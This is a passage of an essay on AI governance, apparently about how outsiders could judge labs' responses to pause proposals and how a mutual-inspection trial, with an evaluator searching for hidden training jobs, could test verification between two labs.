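Some cases will be hard to classify. Kaplan's December reply to Pachocki, for example, both listed faults and suggested other measures. Deadlines would make such cases easier to judge. If a lab promised a draft by March 2027, outsiders would know by April whether it had kept its word.

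A trial of mutual inspection would be especially informative, because a lab that meant to cheat would have the most to lose from it. Two labs could start with rules they already follow for their own reasons, so neither would have to promise the other to restrict its work. One evaluator would check both labs' records and tell each lab only whether the other had kept its rule. Each lab could also hide ten small training jobs for the evaluator to find. If the evaluator found nine, the labs would have some reason to rely on the method in a real pause, but if it found only two, they would need to improve the method first.
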